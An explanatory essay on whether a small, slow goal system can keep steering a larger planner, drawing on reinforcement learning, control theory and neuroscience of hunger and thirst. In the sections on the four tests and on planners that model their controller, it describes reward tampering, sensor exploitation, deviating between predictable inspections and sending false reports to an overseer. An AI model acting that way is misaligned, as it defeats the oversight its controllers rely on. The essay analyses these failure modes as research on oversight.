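# Can a small, slow goal system keep steering a much larger planning system?

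## What it means for a small, slow part to steer a large one

A hungry person sits down on Sunday evening to plan a week of meals. The plan draws on a lot of learned knowledge, such as what is in the freezer, how long lentils take to cook, and that Thursday's guest does not eat pork. The hunger draws on almost none of this. It depends heavily on the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain whose circuits respond to hormones and nutrients in the blood and do not represent guests or lentils. Yet if the hunger grows, the person plans bigger portions and an earlier dinner, and if it fades, they lose most of their interest in the plan.

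The *goal system* determines what counts as good or bad for the whole system. The *planner* models the world, proposes plans and carries them out. The goal system *steers* the planner if a change in the goal system's signal shifts what the planner pursues in the matching direction. These are roles, and neither part has to be an agent with wishes of its own. In a person, both are in the brain. When a company trains a chatbot on human ratings, the raters (and any software that stands in for them) are the goal system and the chatbot is the planner.

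The definition of steering depends on what would happen if the signal changed. Someone who buys groceries every Saturday out of habit ends up fed, but hunger steers the shopping only if more or less hunger would change it. The definition also doesn't require the goals to be good. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that hunger guides people badly in a world full of food. In that case the signal is faulty, but the planner still follows it.

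Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, approached the question through neuroscience. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies its training signals. Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem takes up less than a tenth of the human brain by volume. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), "how can weak supervisors control models much smarter than them?" This worried them because developers steer today's models largely by reinforcing the behaviour that human evaluators rate highly. That method works well when the evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad.

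Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in August 2025 that a mother controlled by her baby is the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that he had long wanted to hardwire goals and guardrails into AI systems as their equivalent of instincts, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. The two men differ on the remedy, but both think AI will need something like a drive. If machines come to outthink people, people will be the small, slow part, so it would be useful to know whether such a part ever stays in control.

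### Reward, policy, value and model

Most of the technical work on this question uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a number. An example of such a system is a robot that delivers parcels in an office building.

The number is the *reward*. Suppose the robot gets +10 for each parcel it delivers, −1 for each minute it spends working, and −30 if its battery dies and a technician has to fetch it. These rewards define the robot's goal but not how to reach it, such as which lifts, corridors or doors to use.

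A *policy* is the rule or network that turns a situation into an action. For example, a policy might be to head for the recipient when there is a parcel on board and the battery is more than a fifth full. It can be a short lookup table or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The policy alone is enough to produce behaviour. Training changes the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more common.

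What the robot should maximise is the reward it collects over time. The usual formula for that total, the *return*, is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward at the next step, R₂ the reward at the step after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. With γ at 0.9, ten points that arrive on the fourth step count for 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. With γ at 1 they count in full.

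A *value function* is a learned estimate of the return still to come from a given situation or plan. If γ stays at 1 and we count only the current delivery, a robot waiting at the lift, four minutes from the recipient, has a value of 10 − 4 = 6. A robot on the far side of the building, nine minutes away, has a value of 1. Both receive the same reward, −1, during the current minute.

If the lift breaks down and the only other route takes nine minutes, the robot's value immediately drops from 6 to 1. That drop can serve as a training signal long before the delivery succeeds or fails. Sutskever gave Patel the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows something has gone wrong without finishing the game. Without a value function, he said, a model may take hundreds of thousands of actions before anyone grades the result, and that one grade has to be used to train every action. He expects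 value functions to make such training more efficient, though he thinks anything they can do is possible without them, only more slowly.

A value function greatly helps a slow goal system steer by turning a rare signal into a frequent one. But the robot learns this function from experience and can learn it wrong. Any error in its estimates becomes an error in what the planner pursues, even if the reward is flawless.

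The last ingredient is a *model of the world*, here a floor map with travel times. It lets the robot compare the lift with the ramp before it moves, which is all *planning* means in this report. The model also makes the robot much easier to steer, because the robot can respond sooner to a change in its goal system. Suppose the owner raises the penalty for a dead battery from 30 to 300. A robot that scores each imagined route by the current reward rule will take the cautious route on its next trip, while one that has only a trained policy will carry on as before until enough failures at the new penalty have retrained it.

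### Three gaps

Being small and being slow are different handicaps, and they tend to come with a third, ignorance. The three are easy to confuse because the human brain seems to have them all.

We can measure the size gap by counting cells or parameters. Burns and colleagues used a model with roughly GPT-2's ability to supervise GPT-4. Both belong to a family of models whose training compute spans a factor of ten million.

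The speed gap is the difference between how often the goal system sends a signal and how often the planner acts. This gap has been widening in commercial AI. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that the longest stretches of unbroken work by the company's programming agent, Claude Code, grew from about 25 minutes in September 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

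The knowledge gap limits what the goal system can take into account. In an example from Burns and colleagues, a person asks a superhuman model for a program and gets back a million lines of intricate code. The person cannot tell whether the code does what they asked or is safe to run. The essay in Asterisk gives an everyday example, in which a researcher makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires and feels ashamed. The bad feeling comes largely from the steering subsystem, which has no representation of "scientist" or "status".

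A system can have any one of these gaps without the other two. The rule that detects checkmate has only a size gap. It takes a few lines of code, while a chess network has millions of parameters, but it can be applied to every position as soon as it arises and is never wrong about who has won. A senior engineer who reviews an equally good colleague once a month has only a speed gap. A patient who is awake during an operation has only a knowledge gap, because the patient's brain is as big as the surgeon's and the patient can speak up at any second, but cannot tell a good suture from a bad one.

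So it matters which gap an experiment tests. The OpenAI set-up tests the gaps in size and knowledge but not speed, because the small model labels every example that the large model trains on. The brain's steering subsystem is also not uniformly slow. Hunger builds over hours, but the subsystem has its own visual system, the superior colliculus, which detects motion, faces and threats and lets it react before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

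Of the three, size alone looks like the smallest problem, judging by the checkmate rule, and knowledge looks like the largest. The brain is somewhat encouraging about knowledge. Patel suggested to Sutskever that it might count as a success of alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals intended for it. The brainstem pushes people towards successful mates, and they still pursue them even though the cortex has to work out what success means in the modern world. Sutskever agreed that this happens and found it mysterious. Evolution could wire a desire to a smell because the nose has a sensor for the chemical, but almost everyone also cares about good standing among their peers, which no organ senses.

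### Ways to act on a planner

A goal system has several routes by which to influence a planner. In the delivery robot they would look like this:

- Broadcast a state. A battery monitor sends one number, the charge level, to every part of the planner, and while it is low all plans that end near a charger gain in appeal.
- Put value on learned ideas. The robot has formed a category of its own, something like "parcels for the legal department", and after several large rewards the category itself becomes attractive.
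- Set subgoals. A small dispatching program orders the robot to be on the fourth floor by ten and leaves the route open.
- Score. A grader rates finished deliveries, and training makes the highly rated kind more common.
- Label. A supervisor supplies the right answer for each example (this parcel is fragile, that one is not), and the planner learns to reproduce the answers.
- Guide at run time. A small add-on shifts the planner's preferences among possible next moves while it is working, with no retraining.
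- Veto. A checker reads the plan and blocks it if it looks bad.

These methods have very different requirements. A broadcast needs little more than a voltmeter. A label needs someone who has the right answer, or nearly, and a veto needs a checker that can recognise a bad plan, so a knowledge gap harms both far more than it harms a broadcast. Subgoals carry a separate risk, because a robot rewarded for reaching the lift, as a step towards delivering parcels, may spend the day riding up and down instead of delivering them.

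These methods also act at different times. Scores and labels change the planner during training, and afterwards only those changes remain. A broadcast or a veto acts while the planner is running and has no direct influence once disconnected.

### Four tests

Whichever route the goal system uses, the same four questions apply.

1. Does the planner's behaviour follow the goal signal?
2. Does it still do so in new situations?
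3. Does it still do so as the planner grows?
4. Does it still do so when the planner can reach the goal system?

The first test is the easiest to run. An experimenter raises the penalty for lateness and checks whether the robot hurries. But each trial covers only one setting and one planner, with a particular strength and degree of access to its own controls. The other tests change these conditions, so passing the first does not guarantee passing the others.

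Suppose every recipient in the training building has a blue nameplate on the door. Delivering parcels and going to blue nameplates then earn the same reward, and the robot may have learned to do either. Raising the reward for delivery makes it speed up, as it should. Suppose the robot is then moved to a second building, where blue plates mark the fire cupboards. If it learned to go to blue plates, a higher reward just makes it take parcels to the cupboards faster.

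A different problem appears as the planner grows. Suppose the +10 comes from a sensor that clicks when a parcel lands on the recipient's shelf. A weak planner can produce clicks only by making deliveries. A stronger one finds that it can lift the parcel off and put it back, for another ten points every few seconds. The goal system had this flaw from the start, but the weaker planner could not find it.

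The evolution of the brain resembles this third test. The telencephalon, the division of the brain that contains the cortex, makes up about 22 percent of brain volume in frogs and 87 percent in humans, yet humans still eat when they are hungry. This is not a clean experiment because the innate circuits also became more elaborate over the same period, so an engineer who enlarges a planner without changing its goal system is trying something harder.

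The fourth test removes the standard assumption in reinforcement learning that the calculation of reward is part of the environment, so that the agent may know exactly how it works but cannot alter it at will. In a real robot, the reward rule is a file on a computer, and a planner with permission to edit that file can give itself any score. Researchers call it *reward tampering* when an agent raises its reward by changing how the reward is produced instead of by doing the task. People also have some access of this kind. For example, a person who is tired of being hungry can take a drug that dulls the appetite.

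A planner can also improve on one test while getting worse on another. Much the same understanding would let a better robot recognise a real delivery in an unfamiliar building, with or without blue plates, and also find the file.

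## How much control a narrow and slow channel can give

Control theory, a branch of engineering mathematics, studies how one system can hold another near a target. Engineers call the steered system, such as a chemical reactor or an aeroplane, the *plant*, and the link that carries information to the controller the *channel*. Several theorems give the minimum information that any controller needs, however well designed. They help to show which handicaps would stop a small, slow goal system from steering a larger planning system, and which only seem to.

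### Requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented an early result of this kind as a game. Player D, who stands for disturbances, picks a row of a table. Player R, the regulator, sees D's choice and then picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is *a*.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
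| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering row 1 with column β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. Without column γ, R has no winning answer to row 3, so at least two different outcomes will occur over many rounds. With only column α left, D alone decides the outcome.

If a table has r rows (disturbances) and c columns (responses), and no column contains the same outcome twice, R can produce any given outcome for at most c of the rows. The r rows must therefore lead to at least r/c different outcomes. With nine disturbances and three responses, for example, there are at least three outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and summed it up as "variety can destroy variety".

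The law also has a form in terms of *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and eight equally likely possibilities make three bits. Write H(D) for the entropy of the disturbance, H(R) for that of the response and H(E) for that of the outcome. A bar means "given", so H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once we know the disturbance. The ban on repeats within a column becomes the assumption that H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). Then

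H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E),

and rearranging gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)].

The bracketed term is the part of the regulator's variety that depends on the disturbance. A regulator that responds at random has plenty of variety, but none of it depends on the disturbance, so the term is zero and the regulator achieves nothing. If there are eight equally likely disturbances and the regulator has only two responses, at least two bits of uncertainty remain in the outcome.

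The assumption about columns is a strong one, because it means that no single response can deal with two different disturbances. Where one response can deal with several, a hypothalamus may still be able to manage a varied life. One of Ashby's exercises has a butler who is expecting one of three guests and doesn't know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can serve whoever comes, since sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs. B. Similarly, a tortoise uses one shell against every kind of bite and blow.

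The law also applies to everything that regulates, and in a brain or an AI system the planner does most of the regulating. In the table above, R can force *b* or *c* as easily as *a*. A goal system that only specified which letter R should produce would need to send about 1.6 bits, once, and R would deal with all the disturbances. In a similar example from Ashby, a husband choosing a car can decide that it must cost less than £1,000 and leave the rest of the selection to his wife.

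Even a very narrow channel can pick out one thing from an enormous number. Ashby imagined a search for a single atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. If someone divides the atoms in half, learns which half contains the right one, and repeats this with that half once a second, the search takes just over four minutes. This works only if the divisions are sensible and the answers are right. A goal system that leaves the dividing to the planner relies on the planner to divide sensibly.

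### The data-rate theorem

Ashby's game has no memory, and each round starts afresh. In most real plants an uncorrected error carries over to the next moment, and in some it grows. A simple case is

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t),

where x is the distance from the target and u is the controller's correction. Left alone, the error doubles at every step.

Suppose the controller knows only that x lies in an interval 8 centimetres wide. One step later the interval is 16 centimetres wide. A one-bit message, "left half" or "right half", brings it back to 8. One bit per step only stops the uncertainty from growing, so the controller needs more than that to bring the plant to its target.

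The *data-rate theorem* generalises this. A linear plant is one whose next state is a fixed weighted sum of its present state and the correction. We can break its motion into components, each of which grows or shrinks by its own factor λ per step. If R now stands for the channel's average rate in bits per step, the controller can hold the plant only if

R > Σ log₂|λ|,

where the sum covers the components that do not shrink on their own. Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, proved general versions of the theorem. Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, explain it by volume. The region in which the plant might be expands at each step by the product of the unstable factors, each message divides that region into smaller ones, and control is possible only if the dividing outpaces the expansion.

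The formula does not include the total number of components. A plant with a million components needs just over 3 bits per step if one component doubles at each step, another quadruples and the rest shrink. A plant with a single component that grows sixteenfold at each step needs more than 4. The requirements are stricter if the channel is noisy, and according to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, each unstable component then needs reliable transport of its own stream of messages. But a large plant is still hard to stabilize only if many of its components grow, or if a few grow fast.

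When messages arrive less often, each one must carry more bits. Suppose the controller of the doubling plant receives a message only every 10 steps. Errors grow 2¹⁰ = 1,024-fold between messages, so each message must carry more than 10 bits. With 11 bits the uncertainty halves from one message to the next, and with 9 it doubles. The required average is still just over one bit per step. The proof by Nair and colleagues uses a controller of this kind, which gets one message at the start of each block of steps and nothing for the rest.

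Sending messages less often makes control less accurate. An error of one millimetre just after a message grows to more than a metre by the next one. Disturbances add to this error. If each step adds a disturbance of up to 1 unit, the disturbances alone can build up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 units over the ten steps. More detail in the previous message can't prevent this, because the disturbances happen after it is sent. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) points out that unknown disturbances and delays never lower the data rate a plant needs.

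Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, worked out how few different messages the sender needs when there are disturbances. If the error grows by a factor a per step, the sender needs ⌊a⌋ + 1 messages, where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down to a whole number. The doubling plant needs three. Any plant with a below 2 needs only two, so one bit per step is enough, and that bit can just be the sign of the error. With disturbances of at most B per step, the error eventually stays within B/(1 − a/2). This limit can be large even though the controller stabilizes the plant. For B = 1, it is 4 units when a is 1.5, 20 when a is 1.9, and 200 when a is 1.99.

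If the disturbances have no upper limit, one of them will eventually push the plant far outside the range the controller expects. Kostina and colleagues solve this by occasionally using a bit to check whether the error is still within its expected bounds. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches over rapidly widening intervals until it locates the plant. This kind of check seems useful for any goal system with a narrow channel, since small corrections don't help once the error is outside the range they assume.

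If the 2 in the equation is changed to ½, an error shrinks to 1/1,024 of its size in ten steps without any messages, and disturbances of up to 1 unit per step never add up to more than 2 units. The logarithm of ½ is negative, so the component adds nothing to the sum, and the scheme of Nair and colleagues gives such components no bits. This plant needs messages only to change its target. People treat a heating system this way when they set the thermostat in October and leave it alone.

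### What a bit of feedback buys

Ashby's law and the data-rate theorem both put a price on control, in bits. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a more general exchange rate. Let X be the state of the plant and C the state of the controller. A controller that acts without observing the plant, which engineers call *open-loop* control, can remove some amount of uncertainty, ΔH_open. A controller that observes first can remove at most

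ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where I(X;C), the *mutual information*, is the number of bits that the controller's state carries about the plant's state. So each bit of observation buys at most one bit of extra control. In a later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, they tightened the statement: ΔH_open has to be the best open-loop result from any starting distribution, because observing the plant changes the uncertainty that the controller then acts on.

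Their main example is a single bit that the controller can either leave alone or flip, like a coin under a cup. If heads and tails are equally likely, a controller that doesn't look leaves them equally likely whatever it does. If it looks, it gains one bit of information and can make the coin show heads every time. If it misreads the coin one time in ten, it gains only 0.53 bits and the coin ends up tails one time in ten. But a controller that could place the coin heads up would never need to look. As with the tortoise's shell and the thermostat, a mechanism that forces many starting points to one end point replaces information.

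Touchette and Lloyd also simulated a chaotic system, the logistic map, in which x at the next step is r·x(1 − x). With r at 3.7825, x jumps about erratically. The map has a fixed point near 0.7355, where x would stay put, but errors near that point grow by a factor of about 1.78 per step. At step 50 they switched on a controller that nudged r slightly whenever x came between 0.725 and 0.745, and x settled near the fixed point. At step 150 they switched the controller off, and the instability came back at once, so the control had to continue to keep x there. By the data-rate theorem, a little over 0.83 bits per step would be enough to hold x near the fixed point.

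This bound has a serious limitation for anyone interested in goals, because entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, not whether they are good. A coin that always lands tails counts as perfectly controlled even if the goal was heads. Touchette and Lloyd treat the power to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control, not the whole of it. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to convex cost functions, which penalise distance from a target that somebody still has to choose.

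### Slow loops around fast ones

Factories routinely use *cascade control*, in which a slow outer loop sets targets and a fast inner loop meets them. In the delivery robot, the outer loop might compare the robot's position with its timetable every few seconds and request a speed. The inner loop would adjust the motor current hundreds of times a second to produce that speed. AI researchers have built similar systems in which a manager network gives a worker network a new goal every few steps.

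The mathematics depends on *separation of time scales*. If the inner loop is much faster, the designer of the outer loop can treat it as already settled. *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) replaces the fast part's motion with an algebraic equation, f₂(x₁, x₂) = 0, so that the fast state x₂ depends only on the current slow state x₁. For the robot, this means pretending that the wheels reach any requested speed instantly. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) gives a working rule that the lower loops should be at least five times faster than the upper ones. Over five of its time constants, an inner loop that closes its gap exponentially closes more than 99 percent of it. If both loops ran at the same speed, the inner loop would close only 63 percent of the gap in the time the outer loop takes to act, and the outer loop would be reacting to an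 unfinished manoeuvre. Designers can still make such a system stable, but *Sensitivity-conditioning* (2021) has to add terms to the controllers to do so.

Engineers deliberately create speed gaps like the one between a goal system and its planner, so the gap is not a defect in itself. An AI agent that works for a long time between messages from its user is like a good inner loop, as long as it spends that time on what the user asked for.

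Most of the argument depends on that proviso. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) describes a system with three layers. The first chooses waypoints, the second plans a smooth path through them, and the third follows the path in real time. The planning layer assumes that the robot will never stray more than 0.05 units from the path in either coordinate, and it tightens its limits to allow for this. If the real error is 0.2 units, a robot following a path 0.05 units from a wall can hit the wall even though the planning layer worked correctly. The main guarantee in *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (2025) also depends on a known tracking precision.

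The outer loop can correct some tracking faults. Suppose the inner loop delivers only five-sixths of the speed requested. The outer loop requests 60 centimetres a second, measures 50, raises the request to 72 and gets 60. This works because a higher request still produces a higher speed, and because the outer loop measures the speed directly. If higher requests produced lower speeds, every correction would increase the error. If the outer loop instead relied on the inner loop to report its own speed, and the report was always 60, the outer loop would detect no error to correct.

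### Drift and observation

The goal system's control therefore depends more on how fast the planner drifts from its goal between signals, and on whether the goal system can observe that drift, than on how big the planner is or how rarely the signals come.

The robot that learned to go to blue nameplates now delivers parcels to fire cupboards. Its battery monitor may be accurate to a tenth of a percent and report every second, but the readings carry no information about cupboards. For this drift I(X;C) is zero, and it would stay zero if the monitor's channel were faster or wider. The owner, who walks past once a week, gets far fewer bits but can detect the drift by seeing a heap of parcels beside a fire hose.

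More bandwidth alone does not close the knowledge gap. The person with the million lines of code has a very wide channel but may get almost no information about safety from it. Making the planner supply evidence that is easy to check might help, since a weak checker can provably verify a strong prover's claims under certain conditions.

### When the planner has a model of its controller

A capable planner may have a detailed model of its goal system, including when that system takes measurements and what it can't detect. A chemical reactor has no such model of its thermostat, so it's not obvious how much of the mathematics still applies to the planner.

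The impossibility results carry over best to a controlled system that plans. Touchette and Lloyd's bound covers nonlinear systems as well as linear ones, and Ashby's proof still holds if player D is a scheming opponent. Clever planning by the plant does not loosen these limits on the controller.

The positive results, which show that enough bits are sufficient for control, are more fragile. Nair and colleagues extend the data-rate theorem to nonlinear plants, but the rate in their formula depends only on growth factors at the target, and their scheme must first use more bits to bring the plant close to it. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that holding a nonlinear system near a point and stabilising it from anywhere are fundamentally different problems, whereas similar methods handle both in linear systems. This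 is a reason for caution about new situations, where a planner may be far from anything it met in training.

The standard theorem also assumes that the plant's behavior is known. Researchers have partly relaxed this assumption. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies plants whose parameters aren't known exactly, and *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a strategy that uses a finite number of bits to stabilize a plant whose growth is unpredictable. But in both cases, the plant doesn't adjust its growth in response to the controller. There is also no agreed way to express a language model's goals as a number x, or to measure the factor by which errors in them grow.

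The one-bit scheme with bounded disturbances works for *any* disturbances of size B or less, including ones picked by an adversary who knows the scheme, so hostility alone does not make it fail. With a = 1.5 and B = 1, a planner that pushes as hard as it can in the worst direction at every step still can't get more than 4 units from the target in the long run. Limits on how much a planner can do in one step are therefore valuable even if it is working against its controller.

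False information does much more damage. All these schemes assume that the sensor reports truthfully. Suppose the same plant is 4 units to the right of its target. If the sensor correctly sends "right", the correction leaves the plant between 2 and 4 units away. If the planner controls the sensor and sends "left", the correction goes the wrong way and the plant ends up between 8 and 10 units away. A planner that can predict the goal system may not have to send false information. If it knows that the goal system checks every tenth step, it can deviate for nine steps and return to where it should be by the tenth. Inspections at irregular times would prevent this, but they wouldn't stop a planner from doing something the goal system can't recognise when it sees it.

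The same modelling ability can also let the goal system keep control with far fewer corrections. An assistant who has worked for the same editor for years knows what the editor would say about a draft and fixes it before sending it, so one remark a month is enough to keep her on course. In the terms used above, her model of the editor has reduced the growth factor from above 1 to below 1. But she could use the same model to work out which mistakes the editor will never notice. Which she does depends on whether she wants the draft to be good or only to pass, and the data-rate theorem does not include that as a variable.

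## How small groups of brain cells set what the whole brain pursues

Over vertebrate evolution, the parts of the brain that learn have grown much more than the parts that supply the drives. Byrnes tracks this growth using the telencephalon, which includes most of the learning structures except the cerebellum. The last column gives the ratio of the telencephalon's volume to that of the rest of the brain.

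| Animal | Telencephalon's share of the brain | Ratio to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 22% | 0.3 |
| Crocodile | 45% | 0.8 |
| Chicken | 51% | 1.0 |
| Some parrots | 77% | 3.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 79% | 3.8 |
| Human | 87% | 6.7 |

Relative to the goal system, the planning system is about 24 times as large in humans as in frogs, yet hunger still steers people. So a planning system can become very large compared with its goal system and still be steered by it.

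This is weaker evidence than it seems about the third test, whether steering survives as the planner grows. Natural selection removed animals whose larger cortex stopped responding to hunger, so biologists today can study only the brains in which control survived. When a company enlarges an AI model, no similar process removes the models in which control fails unless the company builds one.

### Copies and special parts

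The two subsystems also differ in how they are built. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) draws on recent atlases that sort the cells of the whole mouse brain by which genes are active in them. The atlases contain thousands of types of neuron, with most of the variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons.

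Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law, T ∝ Nᵇ, where N is the number of neurons and T the number of types. The exponent b is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. As a hypothetical example, ten times as many neurons would mean about 1.6 times as many types if b were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if b were 1.2.

Their explanation is that the cortex runs a general learning method, so evolution can enlarge it by adding copies of the same small circuit. What a patch of cortex does, such as recognising faces or following music, depends mostly on its inputs. This would explain how the human cortex could double in size compared with the chimpanzee's in only six million years. The steering subsystem handles many unrelated jobs, each with its own rules. Swallowing, for instance, requires a brainstem circuit to activate dozens of muscles in the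 right order while keeping food out of the airway. Chen and Macosko compare such circuits to the part of a company's software that deals with tax codes, where programmers have to write out each rule separately.

On this account, the goal system is small but complex. A chess program needs only its checkmate rule, but an animal can die in many ways and can't try again after dying, so it needs separate aversions to thirst, nausea, loneliness and much else. This probably counts against the hope of steering a large AI with a short reward rule.

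However, the cell counts do not prove the theory. They mostly compare regions within one species, so they do not directly measure how brains change as they evolve. Many cell types in the steering subsystem may also have nothing to do with goals. A swallowing circuit, for example, need not influence what the cortex pursues. Chen and Macosko also credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, so their paper does not independently support his division, although the atlases are independent data. To find out whether a group of cells steers, researchers have to change its activity and watch what the animal does.

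### Eight hundred hunger neurons

AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus named after a protein they release, become more active when an animal goes without food. Researchers can make these neurons fire using *optogenetics*, in which they give the cells a gene for a light-sensitive protein and then shine light on them through an optical fibre in the brain.

In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), Aponte and colleagues found that activating only 800 AgRP neurons made mice eat voraciously within minutes. A mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons, so 800 is about one in 90,000.

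The mice ate more when the light activated more neurons, flashed at a higher frequency or stayed on longer. Stimulating a neighbouring group, the POMC neurons, made the mice eat less and lose weight. Steering requires that changes in the signal shift behaviour in the matching direction, both up and down, as they did here. The effect was also specific, because the mice chose food over water, and innate, because they did so without any training or earlier experience of the stimulation.

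Eating food that is already there could still be a reflex that bypasses the planner, so a better test is whether hunger neurons can make an animal use something it has learned. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) trained mice to press a lever for food pellets. Each pellet required three more presses than the one before. Well-fed mice normally made little effort, but after an hour of AgRP stimulation they pressed the food lever 223 times on average, and a second lever that gave nothing only 28 times.

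The stimulation made food more rewarding, and the mouse used what it had already learned to get the food, so no hypothalamic cell needs to represent the lever. The task is very simple, but the division of labour is the same when a hungry person plans meals.

### Thirst across the brain

To steer a whole brain, a small group of cells has to affect many distant regions. In *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019) recorded how thirst does this. They kept mice short of water and held their heads still in front of a spout. On two-thirds of trials the mice smelled a "Go" odour, and licking the spout then produced water. On the rest they smelled a "No-Go" odour, and licking produced nothing. The mice did about 226 trials per session and responded to almost every Go odour until they had drunk enough and stopped.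 The researchers then gave them about 78 more trials with the same odours. The mice's surroundings were therefore the same in both phases, and the main difference was how thirsty they were.

The team used thin probes covered in electrodes to record 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions, over 87 sessions with 21 mice. Each session captured only about 255 neurons at a time, so the brainwide picture combines many partial recordings.

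In a thirsty mouse, the Go odour set off a wave of activity that began in the smell regions within about 150 milliseconds. By about 300 milliseconds it had reached every region recorded, before the first lick at 860 milliseconds. Of the recorded neurons, 54 percent responded to the task. In a sated mouse, the same odour produced a weaker response that soon died away.

In the second or so before each trial, before any odour arrived, the firing rates of 8,395 neurons, or 35 percent, also tracked whether the mouse was thirsty or sated. These neurons were in every region. As the mice became sated, 3,811 of them fired faster and 4,584 fired more slowly. Thirst therefore changes the pattern of activity across the brain rather than increasing activity everywhere.

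The researchers treated each neuron's firing rate as one coordinate, so the state of the whole population was a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They found the direction in this space that best separated thirsty from sated mice before the odour, and two directions that best separated Go from No-Go trials, one during the odour and one around the time of the reward. The thirst direction lay at 82 and 84 degrees to the other two, so it was almost independent of them. The brain seems to represent thirst separately from the odour and the response to it.

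Thirst then affected how far information about the odour travelled. In sated mice, activity in the smell regions still differed between the two odours. Elsewhere the difference was much harder to detect, and in much of the brain a decoder using neural activity did little better than chance. Allen and colleagues conclude that thirst sets the brain's *initial conditions*. The odour gives the brain the same push in both cases, but that push is enough to cause licking only when the mouse is thirsty.

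All of this could be a side effect of thirst, so the team tested causation in seven mice. Once the mice were sated, the team used light to activate thirst neurons in the subfornical organ, a tiny structure that senses the concentration of the blood. The mice began licking again and responded to 94 percent of Go odours, compared with 97 percent when they were naturally thirsty. The wave of activity also returned. Of the neurons whose firing had slowed as the mice became sated, 67 percent sped up again, and 71 percent of those whose firing had sped up slowed down. When the light went off, behaviour and brain activity returned to the sated pattern.

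The stimulation did not affect every region in the same way. The researchers used activity before the odour to predict whether a mouse was thirsty. With stimulation, activity in several regions, including the orbitofrontal cortex, predicted thirst. Activity in the medial prefrontal and retrosplenial cortex still predicted that the mouse was sated, perhaps because these regions receive information about how much it has recently drunk. The mice licked anyway, which suggests that a goal system can control behaviour while parts of the planner hold contrary information. But the evidence for any single region is limited, because the stimulation experiment included only one to three recordings from each of these cortical areas.

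Allen and colleagues also point out that probably only some of the active regions are necessary for the task, and they don't know whether the pattern is specific to thirst or reflects a more general arousal shared by hunger and other needs. If it is general, the brainwide signal may convey to the planner mainly that something matters, and more specific connections would have to convey that it is water.

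### Fast signals and slow ones

Hunger looks like a slow signal because AgRP neurons respond to hormones such as leptin and ghrelin, whose levels change over hours. In *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, Mandelblat-Cerf, Ramesh and colleagues (2015) found the expected slow rise in AgRP firing in mice, which eat little during the day even when food is freely available. The neurons fired 1.4 times per second on average in the morning and 7.6 times per second in the afternoon.

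But the same cells also change quickly. In hungry mice, their firing dropped within minutes when food, or a spout associated with food, appeared. Other researchers saw the drop begin within seconds, often before the first bite. A slow hormone cannot cause such a fast drop, so the cells must also receive signals from the senses. This was puzzling, because the neurons that drive eating were becoming less active just as the animal began to eat.

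In their 2016 experiments, Chen, Lin and colleagues used light to stimulate AgRP neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, and gave them food only after turning the light off. On the first trial, the mice already ate almost as much as they would after a night without food. Even one minute of stimulation raised the amount they ate in the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. Longer stimulation had a larger effect, up to about 30 minutes. A half-hour wait between the light and the food reduced the effect only modestly.

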